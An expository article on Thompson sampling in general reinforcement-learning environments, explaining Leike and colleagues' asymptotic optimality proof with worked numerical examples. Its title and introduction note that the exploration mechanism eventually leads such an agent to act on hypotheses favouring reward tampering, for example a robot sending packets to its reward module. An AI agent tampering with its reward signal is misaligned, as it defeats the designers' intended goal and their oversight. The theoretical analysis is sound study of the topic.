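# Thompson sampling in general environments: why it converges to optimal behaviour and why it must try reward tampering

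## What kind of agent and environment is this about?

Thompson sampling is a rule for acting under uncertainty. The agent assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about its environment. It picks one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates the probabilities based on what it has seen, and picks again. William R. Thompson published the idea in 1933 as a way of choosing between two options with unknown success rates. Researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

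Most of the theory about Thompson sampling covers slot-machine problems or processes whose states the agent can see and visit repeatedly. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops nearly all of those restrictions and proves that the agent's expected performance still approaches the best possible. The mechanism behind that result also makes the agent eventually act on hypotheses under which interfering with the reward signal is the best plan.

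### The interaction cycle

The agent interacts with its environment in discrete steps. At step $t$, it chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the list of all actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each next percept for every possible history and action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history. The agent does not know the true environment $\mu$, the one it is interacting with.

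Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), has a robot as its example. The robot's actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors. Its reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Only the received reward enters the definitions, that is, the number that reaches the agent, whatever produced it. (A robot that can send packets might send some to the module, and nothing in the definitions rules this out.)

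The setting also separates the agent from its environment, so they affect each other only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program playing chess or Go but, as Leike concedes, less accurate for a machine whose own hardware is part of the world it acts on.

### What "general" allows

In a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, the next reward depends only on the lever the agent pulls. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier observations. Most Atari games fit this description if four successive frames count as one observation. In a partially observable MDP, what the agent sees depends on a hidden state.

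A general environment can go beyond all of these, with the next percept depending on everything since step 1. For example, a door might open at step 5,000 only if the agent pressed a certain button at step 3, even if no percept in between shows that the button was pressed.

We can still describe such an environment in terms of states by treating the whole history as the state. But then there are infinitely many states, and none ever recurs, because every step makes the history longer. The usual proofs that an agent learns therefore don't apply. They assume that the process is ergodic, meaning that whatever the agent does, it gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, and so it can always try again. General environments need not be ergodic, and they may contain traps, which are situations with low reward from which no policy can recover.

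Some mild conditions remain. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. Together with the discounting described next, these conditions guarantee that every environment has at least one optimal policy. Thompson sampling needs this because it follows an optimal policy for whichever hypothesis it draws.

### Value and the effective horizon

An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory attaches a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ to each time step and requires the weights to have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

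$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \cdots}{\Gamma_t}\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all possible continuations of $h_{<t}$ when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$, weighted by their probability. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. For example, an agent that always receives a reward of 0.7 has value 0.7, whatever the discounting. The optimal value $V_\nu^*$ is the highest value any policy attains in $\nu$, and $\pi_\nu^*$ is a policy that attains it.

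The effective horizon answers a practical question about discounting, namely how far ahead the agent has to look before the rest hardly matters:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting, where $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the effective horizon is 44 steps, because $0.9^{43}$ is about 0.0108 and $0.9^{44}$ is about 0.0097. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it is 459 steps.

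In both cases the horizon stays the same as the agent ages, but other discount functions make it grow. With weights $1/t^2$ the horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about $99t$, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead. With weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ the horizon grows more slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{t}$.

### Prior, posterior and mixture

The agent begins with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments, which are its hypotheses, and a prior $w$ that gives each of them a positive probability. Leike and colleagues assume that the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$. This assumption is weak if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every computable environment; Leike points out in the thesis that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable as they stand. That class is far too large for any real computer to handle, but the theory does not cover computational limits.

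Countability matters because it lets every hypothesis, including the true one, have a probability above zero. With a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, the true one usually has probability zero. The convergence proof divides by these probabilities, so it would not work in that case without changes.

After each step the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of $\nu$ is

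$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\xi(h_{<t})}, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu .$$

Here $\nu(h_{<t})$ can be read as the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in the history, given the actions. Only the percepts count as evidence, because the agent chose the actions itself. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ is the prior-weighted average of all the hypotheses and serves as the agent's overall prediction.

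Suppose a lever gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and there are two equally probable hypotheses about it. The probability of a 1 is 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other. Observing a 1 raises the probability of the "0.8" hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3, while observing a 0 lowers it to 1/4. Neither outcome rules the hypothesis out, but if it had made a reward of 1 certain, a single 0 would have reduced its probability to zero permanently. A hypothesis is called refuted if its posterior probability falls to zero, whether immediately, as in that case, or only in the limit.

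### The algorithm

Thompson sampling in this setting can be written in three lines. The designer also chooses in advance a decreasing sequence of positive numbers $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \dots$ that tends to zero.

```
1  repeat forever:
2      draw a hypothesis ρ at random from the posterior w(· | h_<t)
3      follow the ρ-optimal policy π*_ρ for H_t(ε_t) steps
```

Line 1 repeats the process forever, so the agent never treats learning as finished. Line 2 is the only step where the algorithm itself introduces randomness. For example, a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.03 comes up in 3% of draws. The times at which line 2 runs are called resampling steps.

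In line 3 the agent starts following the policy that would be best if $\rho$ were the true environment, and it keeps that policy for a whole effective horizon. A policy is a function of the history, so the agent still reacts to new percepts, but it does so as if $\rho$ were the true environment. The percepts also change the posterior, but this doesn't affect the agent's behaviour until the next resampling step.

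The sequence $\varepsilon_t$ sets how long each sampled policy runs. The agent follows a policy drawn at step $t$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and rewards after that can add at most $\varepsilon_t$ to the policy's value at the time of the draw. As $\varepsilon_t$ goes to zero, so does this remainder, and the blocks get longer, even under geometric discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, for example, a policy drawn at step 100 runs for 44 steps, one drawn at step 10,000 for 88, and one drawn at step 1,000,000 for 132.

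### How it differs from the Bayes-optimal agent

The obvious rival uses the same prior and the same posterior but no randomness. The Bayes-optimal agent chooses the policy with the highest value averaged over all its hypotheses,

$$\pi_\xi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent, is the case in which the hypotheses are all the computable environments and simpler ones have higher prior probability.

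Leike, Lattimore and colleagues contrast the Bayesian agent with Thompson sampling in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (2017), a shortened version of the 2016 paper. The Bayesian agent averages over environments and then optimises, while Thompson sampling averages over the policies that are optimal for each environment. At a resampling step, the Thompson agent's behaviour is the mixture $\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,\pi_\nu^*$, which means it picks one of these policies at random according to the weights $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})$.

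A machine with three levers, simplified from an example in the 2016 paper, is enough to show the difference between the two. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.97. One of levers B and C always gives 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each possibility. The discount factor is 0.9.

The Bayes-optimal agent can pull A for ever, which has value 0.97, or it can pull B once, learn from the result which lever is the good one, and pull that lever from then on. The first pull has a tenth of the total weight and an expected reward of 0.5, so the second plan is worth $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95$. The agent therefore pulls A for ever. A gives the same reward under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 1/2 and the agent never learns which of B and C is the good lever. If A gave a reward of 0.94, the same agent would pull B at once, because exploring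 would then have the higher value.

The Thompson agent never pulls A, because A is not the best lever under either hypothesis. It draws "B is good" or "C is good" with equal probability and pulls the corresponding lever. If the draw is right, it receives 1 at every step. If the draw is wrong, the first 0 refutes the hypothesis, but the agent has committed to a policy of pulling that lever. With $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$ at the first draw, it receives 0 for 44 steps before it draws again. Its value in that case is $0.9^{44}$, about 0.01, and the average over the two cases is roughly 0.505. From step 45 on, it receives 1 at every step in both cases, while the Bayes-optimal agent still receives 0.97.

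Thompson sampling does badly here by the measure the Bayes-optimal agent maximises, and it does worse as the number of levers grows. Leike and colleagues consider $n$ uncertain levers, one of which is good, and a safe lever that gives slightly less reward than the good one. The Thompson agent tries about $n/2$ levers on average before it finds the good one. Over $n$ steps it forgoes about $n/2$ in reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent forgoes only $n$ times the small difference in reward between the good lever and the safe one.

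The gap can also close completely, depending on what counts as a single hypothesis. In some classes, including one that Hutter uses for AIXI, the mixture $\xi$ is a member of the class. A designer may then give $\xi$ a prior probability such as 0.99. Its posterior probability stays at 0.99 whatever happens, so the Thompson agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 99% of its draws.

### Where the rule came from

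Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, was interested in planning research and in using data, however meagre, to guide action that cannot wait for more. Let $P$ be the probability, on present evidence, that treatment 1 is better than treatment 2. Thompson's rule, restated in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), is to use treatment 1 for a share $P$ of the cases, rather than wait for a verdict and then drop one treatment. Thompson's reason was that this is the only share for which the risk of wrongly assigning a case to treatment 1 equals the risk of wrongly assigning it to treatment 2. Drawing a hypothesis about both success rates and using whichever treatment is better under it is equivalent, because treatment 1 is better under the drawn hypothesis with probability $P$.

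To avoid the arithmetic, Thompson built a machine from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings, some of them dulled with copper sulphate. The order in which the shuffled balls lined up determined which treatment was used. He did four runs of 40 trials each, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. The treatment that always failed was selected 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

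In a bandit, the agent can draw a new hypothesis before every pull without losing anything, because a single pull is a complete test. When plans take several steps, drawing a new hypothesis at each step can interrupt a test before it is finished. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) brought Thompson sampling to MDPs and argued for keeping each sampled hypothesis longer so that exploration stays consistent. The agent keeps it for a whole trial or, where there are no separate trials, for a number of steps related to how far ahead it needs to plan.

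Suppose a plan pays off only after 44 particular actions in a row, and is optimal under a hypothesis with posterior probability 1/2, while the other hypotheses favour different actions. If the posterior stays fixed, an agent that draws a new hypothesis from it at every step completes the plan with probability $0.5^{44}$, about one in 17.6 trillion. An agent that keeps each draw for 44 steps completes it with probability 1/2.

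*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) first proposed the rule for general environments, under the name "Bayesian control rule". It starts from a collection of expert controllers, each built for one environment, and derives the single agent that stays closest on average to the expert for the true environment. This agent uses Thompson sampling with a new draw at every step, provided it does not treat its own actions as evidence. If it did, it would grow more confident in a hypothesis merely because it had acted on it.

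Ortega and Braun's convergence proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses and needs two further conditions, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness, which they liken to ergodicity, limits how far the evidence against each hypothesis can stray from its expected course. Consistency requires any hypothesis that the agent cannot tell from the truth while it behaves optimally to have the same optimal policy as the truth.

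Leike and colleagues adopted Strens's suggestion of holding each draw for a planning span, which they defined precisely as the effective horizon. Their result needs neither condition, and their class of hypotheses may be infinite. Their conclusion is somewhat weaker, though. With probability 1, Ortega and Braun's agent comes to choose its actions as the right expert would, whereas Leike and colleagues show that their agent's expected shortfall in value goes to zero.

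## Why does the agent's performance approach the best possible?

At any given step, the Thompson agent's value in the true environment may fall short of the optimal value. The main theorem of Leike and colleagues is that the expected shortfall tends to zero, whichever environment in the class is the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty, \text{ for every } \mu\in\mathcal{M}.$$

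Here $\pi_T$ is the Thompson policy, and the expectation averages over the histories it produces in $\mu$. Both values start from the same history, so the theorem compares the agent with a fully informed policy that takes over in the agent's current situation. This is asymptotic optimality "in mean", one of several forms. Leike and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier results of this kind, the theorem needs no further assumptions about the discount function.

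The proof shows that the agent's performance approaches the best possible at the steps where it resamples an environment. The argument does not hold between those steps, and in some classes of environments, performance does fall short again there. Understanding why requires the proof, so the proof comes first.

### The idea

A hypothesis keeps its posterior weight only if it predicts the agent's percepts well. Those percepts depend on the agent's actions, and at each resampling step the agent adopts the optimal policy of hypothesis $\nu$ with probability equal to the weight of $\nu$. If that weight never drops below 0.2, the agent adopts this policy in at least a fifth of its draws, on average. A hypothesis that predicts the results of this policy badly would therefore lose its weight, so every hypothesis that keeps its weight has to be accurate about what happens under the optimal policy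 of every other such hypothesis.

Suppose the agent draws a surviving hypothesis $\rho$. The predictions of $\rho$ are accurate for its own optimal policy $\pi_\rho^*$ and also for $\pi_\mu^*$, the policy that is really best. Under $\rho$, the policy $\pi_\rho^*$ is worth at least as much as $\pi_\mu^*$. Since $\rho$ estimates both values nearly correctly, $\pi_\rho^*$ can't be much worse than $\pi_\mu^*$ in reality.

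Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a more pictorial version of the argument, which sorts the hypotheses into three groups. Good hypotheses have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Overestimating hypotheses have an optimal value above the true one, so they lose weight when the agent acts on them and gets lower rewards than they predict. Underestimating hypotheses have an optimal value below the true one and are harder to rule out. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5 and lever B always gives 0.7, but under some hypothesis B gives only 0.3. An agent that acts on this hypothesis pulls A, receives the 0.5 it expected, and learns nothing. It gets evidence against the hypothesis when it draws a good hypothesis, pulls B, and receives 0.7 instead of 0.3.

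The true environment is in the good group, so the agent never stops drawing environments from that group. This argument is easy to make rigorous if all the environments are deterministic, because then a single wrongly predicted reward refutes a hypothesis. In a stochastic environment a disappointing run may be bad luck, and Leike and colleagues use a different, more statistical proof.

### The posterior weights settle down

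In the earlier example, a lever gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.4. A reward of 1 raises the weight of the "0.8" hypothesis from 1/2 to 2/3, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 1/4. The agent's mixture assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 1, so the expected new weight is $0.6\times\tfrac23+0.4\times\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, the same as the current weight. This holds for every hypothesis at every step, as long as the expectation is taken under the agent's mixture.

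A process with this property is a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. The average here uses the mixture $\xi$, while the percepts come from $\mu$. But $\xi$ gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so any event with probability zero under $\xi$ also has probability zero under $\mu$. The weights therefore converge with probability 1 in the true environment too.

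They needn't converge to 0 or 1. Two hypotheses with identical predictions along the agent's path keep the same ratio of weights for ever.

The weight of the truth can't converge to zero. Its inverse is

$$\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}=\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{\xi(h_{<t})}{\mu(h_{<t})},$$

and when $\mu$ generates the percepts, this quantity never rises on average from one step to the next. A nonnegative process like that converges to a finite number, so the weight itself stays above zero. A standard inequality for such processes (Ville's) even puts a number on it: the probability that the weight ever falls to a $K$-th of its starting point is at most $1/K$. If the truth starts with a prior probability of 0.2, the chance that its weight ever falls to 0.002 is at most 1%.

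### Predictions merge on the agent's own path

The total variation distance $D(P,Q\mid h)$ measures how far apart the predictions of $P$ and $Q$ are after history $h$. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The version $D_m$ covers events up to step $m$, and $D_\infty$ covers the whole infinite future.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if $Q$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $P$, then the predictions of $Q$ merge with those of $P$, meaning that $D_\infty(P,Q\mid h_{<t})$ tends to zero with $P$-probability 1. The mixture $\xi$ meets this condition for every hypothesis in the class because it gives each one positive weight.

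Suppose the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the first ten pulls give eight 1s and two 0s. The weight of the true hypothesis is then about 0.966. The event that the long-run frequency of 1s is 0.8 has probability 1 under the true hypothesis and about 0.966 under the mixture. No event has a larger difference between its two probabilities, so the distance is about 0.034. This distance shrinks to zero as the pulls continue.

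Merging holds for any policy $\pi$, but only for predictions about what happens under $\pi$, so it isn't enough on its own to prove the theorem. The Bayes-optimal agent that pulls the safe lever forever predicts its own rewards perfectly but never finds out that another lever is better.

The proof uses merging in an averaged form. Let

$$F^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,D_\infty(\nu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h_{<t}),$$

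where $\nu^\pi$ is the probability distribution over histories when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. This is the expected distance between the mixture and a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and Leike and colleagues show (as their Lemma 5) that its expectation in the true environment tends to zero. The calculation is short:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[F^\pi]\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi^\pi[F^\pi]\;=\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\big[D_\infty(\nu^\pi,\xi^\pi\mid h_{<t})\big]\;\to\;0.$$

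The inequality holds because $\xi$ is at least $w(\mu)$ times $\mu$. The equality follows from Bayes' rule, because averaging over the mixture's histories and weighting by the posterior is the same as drawing $\nu$ from the prior and letting $\nu$ generate the history. Each term of the sum converges to zero by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. The whole sum therefore converges to zero too, since each term is at most $w(\nu)$ and these weights add up to 1.

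### A draw is almost always a good predictor

Let $\beta$ be a small error in value and $\delta$ a small probability. Since the posterior weights converge, there is a finite set $\mathcal{M}'$ of hypotheses whose weights have positive limits and, from some time on, sum to more than $1-\delta$.

Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the martingale property prevents the weight from moving on to new hypotheses forever. Under the mixture, the expected limit of each weight equals the hypothesis's prior probability, so the expected limits add up to 1. The limits themselves can't add up to more than 1, so with probability 1 they add up to exactly 1, and finitely many of them make up nearly all of that total.

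Let $w_{\min}$ be the smallest weight that any member of $\mathcal{M}'$ ever has. It is positive because $\mathcal{M}'$ is finite and each member's weight never reaches zero or tends to zero. We can include $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}'$ because its weight also never reaches zero or tends to zero.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average $a$ reaches $b$ with probability at most $a/b$. Here the quantity is the distance between the mixture and a drawn hypothesis, and its average is $F^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})$. Once this average is below $\delta\beta w_{\min}^2$, the hypotheses at a distance of $\beta w_{\min}^2$ or more have total posterior weight below $\delta$, so a draw misses them with probability above $1-\delta$.

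The truth isn't one of them either, provided we chose $\delta$ smaller than its weight. The drawn hypothesis $\rho$ and the truth $\mu$ are then both within $\beta w_{\min}^2$ of the mixture, so they are within $2\beta w_{\min}^2$ of each other.

### From the agent's path to each optimal policy

So $\rho$ and $\mu$ nearly agree about what will happen when the agent acts as $\pi_T$. But the proof needs them to agree about what happens under $\pi_\rho^*$ and under $\pi_\mu^*$ separately. At a resampling step, $\pi_T$ is a random choice among such policies, so one might worry that errors under different policies cancel. For example, $\rho$ might give too much probability to a reward of 1 under one policy and too little under another, and so look accurate on average.

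The errors can't cancel, because a history records the actions as well as the percepts. "The agent pulled B and got 1" and "the agent pulled C and got 1" are different events. More exactly, let $x$ be a possible continuation of the current history $h$. Its probability is a product of two factors, one for the actions and one for the percepts, and so

$$\mu^{\pi}(x\mid h)-\rho^{\pi}(x\mid h)=\pi(x\mid h)\,\big[\mu(x\mid h)-\rho(x\mid h)\big].$$

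The policy doesn't appear inside the brackets, so it can change the size but not the sign of the difference between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ give $x$. The differences under the various policies therefore add up instead of cancelling.

Over the block that follows a resampling step, the distance under $\pi_T$ is therefore exactly the weighted average of the distances under the policies it might adopt:

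$$D_m(\mu^{\pi_T},\rho^{\pi_T}\mid h)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu\mid h)\,D_m(\mu^{\pi_\nu^*},\rho^{\pi_\nu^*}\mid h).$$

A single term of the sum can't exceed the total, so the distance under $\pi_\nu^*$ is at most the distance under $\pi_T$ divided by the weight of $\nu$. The positive lower bound on the weights keeps this divisor from approaching zero. This is the only step of the proof that uses the mechanism of Thompson sampling, by which the agent follows each surviving hypothesis's optimal policy with at least a fixed probability.

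Leike and colleagues divide by $w_{\min}^2$ instead of $w_{\min}$ to cover steps in the middle of a block too, where the effective horizon runs into the next block. To follow $\pi_\nu^*$ for the whole horizon, the agent then has to draw $\nu$ twice in a row, which has probability at least $w_{\min}^2$ in their calculation. It never needs a third draw because $\varepsilon_t$ decreases, so the next block always lasts at least until the end of the current horizon. At a resampling step the horizon and the block coincide, so one factor would be enough, but dividing by the square is still valid because $w_{\min}$ is at most 1. Either way, $\mu$ and $\rho$ are within $2\beta$ of each other under both $\pi_\rho^*$ and $\pi_\mu^*$.

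### From predictions to values

If two environments make similar predictions under a policy, the policy has similar values in both. Its value is the expected discounted reward, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The expectations of such a quantity under two distributions $P$ and $R$ differ most when the quantity is 1 on the set $A$ of outcomes to which $P$ gives more probability than $R$, and 0 elsewhere. The difference is then $P(A)-R(A)$, which is at most the total variation distance. This bound is Lemma 2 in the 2016 paper. It applies to the rewards within the horizon, and the rewards beyond it can contribute at most $\varepsilon_t$, which is below $\beta$ once $t$ is large. The values in $\mu$ and $\rho$ therefore differ by less than $3\beta$ under either of the two policies.

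The last step is a chain of inequalities, all at the same history:

$$V_\mu^*=V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\;<\;V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}+3\beta\;\le\;V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}+3\beta\;<\;V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}+6\beta.$$

The first strict inequality replaces the true environment with the drawn one, and the second changes it back. The middle inequality holds because $\pi_\rho^*$ is optimal in $\rho$, and this is the only step in the proof that uses optimality.

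The agent follows $\pi_\rho^*$ only until the end of the block, when it draws again. It can lose at most another $\varepsilon_t$ this way, so strictly the bound is $7\beta$, but $\beta$ can be as small as we like. Leike and colleagues bound the total probability of failure by $6\delta$, allowing $\delta$ for a history that hasn't settled down, $\delta$ for a draw outside $\mathcal{M}'$ and $4\delta$ for a draw that predicts badly. (The 4 comes from comparing the posterior in mid-block with the one the agent drew from.) The shortfall is never more than 1, so its expectation is at most about $7\beta+6\delta$, which tends to zero as $\beta$ and $\delta$ do.

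### Three hypotheses with numbers

Suppose three hypotheses survive, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent has four buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let the discounting be so steep that the next reward has 99.9% of the discount weight. With $\varepsilon_t=0.001$, a block then lasts one step. The entries are the probabilities of a reward of 1.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Button a | Button b | Button c | Button d |
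|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ (the truth) | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.10 |
| $\rho$ | 0.3 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.698 | 0.60 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 | 0.35 |

Button a is best under $\mu$, b under $\rho$ and c under $\sigma$. The agent presses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Averaging the columns gives the mixture's predictions of 0.6997 for a, 0.6996 for b and 0.6988 for c. On the agent's path, the distance from the mixture is 0.00049 for $\mu$, 0.00093 for $\rho$ and 0.00097 for $\sigma$. The weighted average of these distances, 0.000718, is the one-step version of $F$.

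The proof uses only that average and the weights, rather than the full table. By Markov's inequality, hypotheses at a distance of 0.004 or more from the mixture have a total weight of at most $0.000718/0.004$, or about 0.18. Even the lightest hypothesis has weight 0.2, so all three must be within 0.004 of the mixture and therefore within 0.008 of each other.

The agent presses each of the three recommended buttons with probability at least 0.2, so any two hypotheses differ by less than 0.008/0.2 = 0.04 on each of those buttons. Later rewards add 0.001 to this bound, so the hypotheses' values differ by less than 0.041, and going through the chain twice gives a shortfall below 0.082. The general proof divides by $0.2^2$ instead, which would give bounds of 0.2 on the distance and 0.402 on the shortfall.

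The real loss is far smaller than the bound. In the worst case, the agent draws $\sigma$ and presses c, which gives 1 with probability 0.698, when a would have given 1 with probability 0.700. The bound is crude, but it shrinks in proportion to $F$, which tends to zero.

The three hypotheses give very different probabilities for button d, but this doesn't affect the result. Button d isn't the best choice under any of them, so the agent never presses it and never learns which probability is correct. It doesn't need to, because the true probability is one of those in the column, and all of them are below 0.69. The agent learns enough to act well, which can be much less than it would need to identify its environment.

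### Which quantities are random

The weight $w_{\min}$ is the smallest over the whole infinite history, including the part after step $t$. The set $\mathcal{M}'$ also depends on the future, since what the agent goes on to see determines which hypotheses survive. Waiting until $F$ is below $\delta\beta w_{\min}^2$ therefore seems to depend on a threshold that nobody can know.

We can replace $w_{\min}$ by a constant if we allow a few exceptions. Because $w_{\min}$ is positive with probability 1, it exceeds some fixed $c>0$ on all but a small fraction of histories. For instance, it might exceed 0.01 on 99.5% of them. With $c$ fixed, the threshold $\delta\beta c^2$ is also fixed, so by Lemma 5, $F$ is below it with high probability at every late enough step. With $\beta=\delta=0.01$ and $c=0.01$, the threshold is $10^{-8}$.

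We must choose $\beta$ and $\delta$ first, then $c$, then $t$. The exceptional histories are those where some surviving weight falls below $c$, where the weights haven't settled by step $t$, or where $F$ is still too large. Together they have probability at most $\delta$, and the shortfall on each is at most 1, so they add at most $\delta$ to the expected shortfall. At each late step most histories are fine, but the exceptions may change from step to step, which is why the conclusion is about an expectation.

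### The steps between two draws

So far the history has always ended at a resampling step. Leike and colleagues apply the same inequalities at every step of the block, but one of them fails partway through the block. If the agent drew $\rho$ at step $t_0$ and has since taken an action that $\pi_\mu^*$ would never take, the probability that it is following $\pi_\mu^*$ is zero, not $w(\mu\mid h_{<t_0})$.

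Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write the policy out step by step in a way that makes this visible. In mid-block, the probability that the current draw is $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t_0})\;\frac{\pi_\nu^*(\text{actions since }t_0)}{\pi_T(\text{actions since }t_0)},$$

and the fraction is zero if $\pi_\nu^*$ rules out any of those actions.

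This can make a real difference to the result. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$. The lengths of the blocks depend only on $t$, so an environment can run on the same timetable. Each block, starting from some late step, begins with a choice between a left and a right door. The agent at once receives a reward of 1 or 0, like the toss of a coin, and after that 0.5 at every step until the block ends. There are two hypotheses with equal weight:

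- Under $\mu$, the truth, the coin behind the right door pays with probability $0.5+1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which the block began, and the one behind the left door pays with probability 0.5. On the last step of a block, an agent behind the left door can press a switch and get 1 instead of 0.5.
- Under $\rho$, the left coin is the one with the extra $1/t$, and pressing the switch gives 0.

Under $\mu$, the best plan is to take the right door. The switch adds a reward of 0.5, but it comes so late in the block that, after discounting, it adds less than the better coin does. For a block that starts at step 10,000 and lasts 88 steps, the switch adds $0.5\times0.9^{87}$, or about 0.00005, while the better coin adds 0.0001. Under $\rho$, the best plan is to take the left door and press nothing.

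The agent therefore never presses the switch. The coins are the only other evidence, and their biases shrink too fast for the flips to ever settle which hypothesis is true, so both keep a positive probability forever. At the start of each block, the agent loses almost nothing by drawing $\rho$, as the proof requires. But whenever it has drawn $\rho$ and reached the last step of the block, it passes up an extra 0.5 on a reward that now has a tenth of the remaining weight. This shortfall of 0.05 recurs in roughly half of all blocks, without end.

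So the theorem holds at resampling steps for every countable class, but not at every step. How much can go wrong in between depends on how much discount weight is left. An informed policy could always copy the agent up to step $t$ and take over there, which means that

$$\text{expected shortfall at } t\;\le\;\frac{\Gamma_{t_0}}{\Gamma_t}\times\text{expected shortfall at } t_0.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the shortfall ten steps into a block is at most 2.9 times the shortfall at the draw, so it still tends to zero. The bound becomes useless only late in a long block, when nearly all the discount weight, measured from the draw, lies on steps already taken.

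A richer class may avoid the problem. If it also contained a hypothesis under which the best plan is to take the left door and then press the switch, the agent would eventually draw that hypothesis, press the switch, and find out that $\rho$ is wrong. It is less clear whether this always happens in a class as large as all computable environments. The question matters for Wyeth and colleagues, who rely on the theorem at every step. They use it to show that in an unknown game, players who all use Thompson sampling over a suitable class come ever closer to playing best responses to one another.

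### Why the agent has to stay with its draw

Shorter blocks might avoid trouble that comes from the late part of long ones, but they could also cut exploration short. Leike and colleagues argue that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, and for a whole effective horizon each time.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* supports this with an example, given here with numbers for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The agent can stay at home and receive 0.05 at every step, or walk down a corridor for 22 steps with no reward on the way. Under one hypothesis, there is nothing at the end. Under each of infinitely many others, a door at the end opens at some particular step $k$, and behind it the agent receives 1 at every step. Once the door is open, the walk is worth about 0.1, twice as much as staying at home. But the corridor looks the same whether or not there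 is an open door at the end, so an agent that turns back after 21 steps has learnt nothing. Because $k$ can be any number, an agent that stops trying the corridor for good will miss every door that opens later.

Suppose the hypotheses that favour the corridor hold a fifth of the weight. An agent that commits to its draw completes the walk with probability 0.2. An agent that draws again at every step completes it with probability $0.2^{22}$, or about one in $2.4\times10^{15}$, for the same reason as with the 44-step plan earlier. In the proof, this number would replace $w_{\min}$. We could then infer something about the corridor only if agreement on the agent's own path were better than one part in $10^{15}$.

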